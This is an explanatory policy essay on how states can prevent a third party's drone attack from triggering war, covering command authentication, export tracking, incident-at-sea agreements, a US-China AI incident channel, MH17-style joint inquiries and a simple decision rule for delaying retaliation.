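B can keep C from commanding B's drones by attaching an authentication code to every order. The ground station calculates the code from the order, a running number and a secret key. The drone holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. The running number lets the drone reject a genuine order that C has recorded and sent again. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being correct. According to NTI, Johnson also recommends authentication codes for nuclear command systems. Signed satellite signals, such as Galileo's, give navigation similar protection.

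B can guard against an intruder in the ground station by requiring a second office to approve each attack order with its own key.

None of this stops C from flying a drone it bought or captured. B can't collect drones that fall in enemy territory, but it can design them to erase their keys and software. It can also require customers to record serial numbers and report losses. The United States does this for some exported weapons, but such records are hard to maintain in a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.69 billion in weapons sent to Ukraine under the strictest rules.

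If B reported a drone missing before the attack, the report would support its later denial. A guilty B could exploit this by reporting a drone lost in March and using it in May, so someone neutral would have to check the reports. B might also prefer to give its list of losses to a neutral party rather than publish it, because a public list would show its enemies how many drones they had brought down.

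### Why a secret weapon cannot broadcast its owner

Military aircraft already identify themselves to their own side. A radar operator sends a coded challenge, and a device on the aircraft returns a reply that requires a secret key. The system identifies friendly aircraft but cannot identify any others. B could also let A identify its patrol drones by having them broadcast a digital signature that A could check with a public key.

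An attack drone can't identify itself this way, because any signal that lets A recognize it also helps A find it and shoot it down. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, since A can take a bearing on a transmission it cannot read. Replying only to a challenge doesn't solve it either, because A could keep sending challenges.

B's attack drone would therefore fly without broadcasting a signature. C's copy would do the same because C doesn't have B's key, so A couldn't use the missing signature to tell them apart. If B's patrol drones normally identify themselves, the missing signature would at least make an accident a less likely explanation. But the scheme would mislead A if C hijacked one of those patrol drones, which would keep broadcasting B's genuine signature until it hit the frigate.

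*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, similarly lists a drone's owner and whether the drone is flying autonomously among the things other states cannot readily verify. Position, markings and broadcasts are easier to verify because observers can compare them with what they see or detect by radar.

### Rules of behaviour since 1972

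In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone aboard. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of ship-bumping, low passes and mock attacks before the crash. The United States had already proposed talks that March, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement required commanders to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and not simulate attacks. The two sides also exchanged information about incidents.

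CNAS finds that the agreement made collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships bumped American ships again in the 1980s. Other countries copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement.

A second US–Soviet agreement, signed in 1989, comes closer to the problem of outside interference. Under the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), forces that detected dangerous interference with their command networks could tell the other side, which had to stop if it found that its own forces were responsible. The agreement does not provide for interference by a third party, but an honest denial would give both sides a reason to look for one.

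The agreement is also written for craft with somebody aboard. Personnel who stray across a border have to keep trying to make contact and then follow instructions. If a drone strayed, its operators would have to make contact, and they might not know that it had crossed the border.

The superpowers once discussed catalytic war directly. In April 1970 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov sought measures to prevent war through a "provocative attack by a third party", according to a telegram quoted in the notes to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). His only concrete suggestion was to limit where missile submarines could patrol. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought a later Soviet note seemed almost to propose an alliance against provocative countries. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he says the technical means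 of notification should be manageable but the political implications are a separate matter.

In 1971 the two governments settled for an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" is useful to copy because it lets a government report an incident before it knows who caused it.

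Announcing an activity in advance is more convincing than explaining it afterwards. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on announcing ballistic missile launches as still a model of cooperation that can survive political tension. A more ambitious plan for a joint data centre failed because of mistrust and disputes over missile defence. Missile launches are rare enough to announce one by one, but B could hardly announce every drone patrol.

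### An agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would agree on how autonomous systems should behave near other countries' forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline. The rules would cover visible behaviour, such as whether a drone keeps its distance, because outsiders can't inspect its code.

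The best rules would leave any state that broke them worse off. If every country announced that its autonomous ships would fire only after being fired on, no country would gain much by shooting first. But such rules can collapse when technology changes the incentives. Older laws of naval war required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire, and submarine crews stopped complying in the First World War. Another proposed measure would close some areas to autonomous systems, although the most dangerous areas are often those with disputed ownership.

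Progress has been slow. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the idea. A participant at the resulting workshop believed that people spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous work combined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still presents the agreement as a possibility.

CNAS's 2024 report suggests that the United States first declare its own rules alongside its allies, then negotiate small changes to existing agreements with China. It also recommends giving uncrewed systems a way to signal that they are out of control. Ships already do this with two red lights, one above the other, which a drone boat could switch on automatically when it lost its link.

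### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a system for incidents that threatened national security.

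The White House announced an agreement within a week. Its statement refers to a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence", while China's refers to "AI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

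In November Bessent said that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

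Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving either side's AI models, a trigger that might not cover a case like the frigate's. A pre-programmed drone contains no such model, and in the first hour A would not know how autonomous the drone was. A trigger based on the effect, such as any death caused by an uncrewed system of unknown origin, would avoid both problems.

Hotlines also depend on both governments being willing to use them. CNAS observes that China seems to treat military communication channels as a reward for better American behaviour rather than a tool for managing tension. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. India did not use its hotline with Pakistan after the BrahMos launch in 2022. In May 2025, however, the two countries' heads of military operations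 agreed by phone to the ceasefire that ended four days of fighting.

### Joint investigation and the lesson of MH17

An inquiry that includes other countries is harder to dismiss than the victim's own, but it can take years. After a missile destroyed Flight MH17 in July 2014, fighting delayed recovery of the wreckage until November. The Dutch Safety Board took 15 months to publish its finding that a Buk missile was responsible. A criminal investigation by several countries took 26 months to identify the launch field and almost four years to name the Russian brigade that the launcher came from. The verdict came more than eight years after the crash.

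Russia took part in the safety inquiry and commented on the draft, but it never accepted the conclusions, and in 2015 it vetoed a proposed UN tribunal. It also objected to being excluded from the criminal investigation when Ukraine was included. The inquiries were more successful in persuading others. In 2025 both the UN's civil aviation body and the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible. Similarly, A would need an inquiry mainly to persuade its own parliament and allies, or to clear B if B was innocent, rather than to make a guilty B confess.

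The MH17 investigation also suggests a way to share evidence while protecting secrets. The United States did not publish its intelligence about the launch, but it let a Dutch prosecutor examine secret material and gave investigators a written summary that they could use. A neutral examiner could similarly examine B's stock lists and flight logs. The examiner would work in B's building, take nothing away, and answer only questions that A and B had agreed on, such as whether a drone was missing that night or whether anyone had sent an attack order. Tamper-evident logs would make the answers more reliable.

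A and B should choose the examiner and a laboratory before any crisis. In 2026, Iran offered a joint inquiry only after the strikes, when its neighbours had little reason to trust any arrangement it proposed.

### Lies, exposed weaknesses and catalysts that sign nothing

An adversary can lie over a hotline or use the call to gain time, so A should give more weight to actions it can check. If B says that it has grounded its drones, for example, A can use radar to check whether they return. The line also needs authentication, because C might try to fake a call from B's admiral, especially now that software can imitate voices.

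Openness has military drawbacks. Explaining why B's drones could not have carried out an attack may reveal their range or blind spots. Sharing test methods could similarly help a rival field more effective weapons, according to the 2021 CNAS report. The 2024 report says China tends to believe that verification can favour the stronger side. These drawbacks are reasons to give an examiner narrow access rather than exchange data broadly.

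C, a terrorist group or hostile state outside the agreement, would not sign it, but A and B don't need C's signature because the agreement only has to change how they treat each other. A worse problem is that C could exploit the rules. If A and B closed part of the strait to armed drones, C could fly a copy of B's drone through it to make B appear to have broken the agreement. CNAS warns that in a crisis a violation could seem to justify escalation. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes an official as saying of the 2014 code for naval encounters in the Pacific that anyone intent on causing trouble would do so "no matter what".

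### The frigate, hour by hour

Suppose that B is innocent. C bought a drone of B's model from one of B's customers and launched it from a fishing boat.

| Time after the hit | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A's commander expects a second drone and asks to attack B's nearest ship | A calls B's naval staff. B denies the attack and recalls its drones, which A watches on radar |
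| Hours 1 to 6 | B fears retaliation and sends its missile boats to sea. A takes this for preparation for another attack | B keeps its boats in port and publishes a hash of that night's flight logs |
| Hours 6 to 24 | Divers find the engine. A's newspapers name B | Divers find the engine. The neutral keeper matches its serial number to a drone that B exported three years ago |
| Day 2 | A bombs B's naval base, intending a single limited strike | The examiner finds no missing drone or attack order in B's records. The customer admits that it resold the drone |
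| Day 3 | B, which has done nothing, fires on A's ships | A moves its ships out of range and starts tracing fishing boats |

The better outcome, with the measures in place, depends on a good deal of luck. C might have removed the serial number, or the customer might have refused to answer. A would then have only B's restraint and the examiner's report as evidence, which could justify waiting but would not prove who attacked.

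If B were guilty, its denial and the recall of its drones might look much the same. B could use the three days to hide evidence and disperse its forces. A therefore has to weigh that loss against the danger of attacking an innocent country. Let *p* be A's belief that B is guilty, *q* the chance that three days of investigation would clear an innocent B, *L* the harm from striking an innocent B and *D* the harm from giving a guilty B three days. If the investigation never wrongly clears a guilty B, A should wait when

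(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *p* × *D*.

In the earlier example, A was 88 per cent sure of B's guilt after it recognised the drone. If *q* is 0.4, waiting is better if a mistaken strike would do more than about 18 times as much harm as the delay. A register and a pre-arranged examiner might raise *q* to 0.8, which would lower that threshold to about nine times. Fear of a second attack raises *D*, but A can lower *D* by moving its ships and adding air defences, which it can do without knowing who fired.

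If A decides to strike anyway, it could choose an empty launch site, warn B to clear it and say that it will do no more unless someone attacks again. These limits may not prevent escalation. India described its first strikes in May 2025 as measured and said that it had avoided Pakistani military targets, but Pakistan fought back and the exchanges spread to air bases before the two armies' operations chiefs spoke. An innocent B would have even less reason than Pakistan to accept a limited strike as fair, so A should keep its communication line to B open after the strike and tell B what evidence would change its mind.
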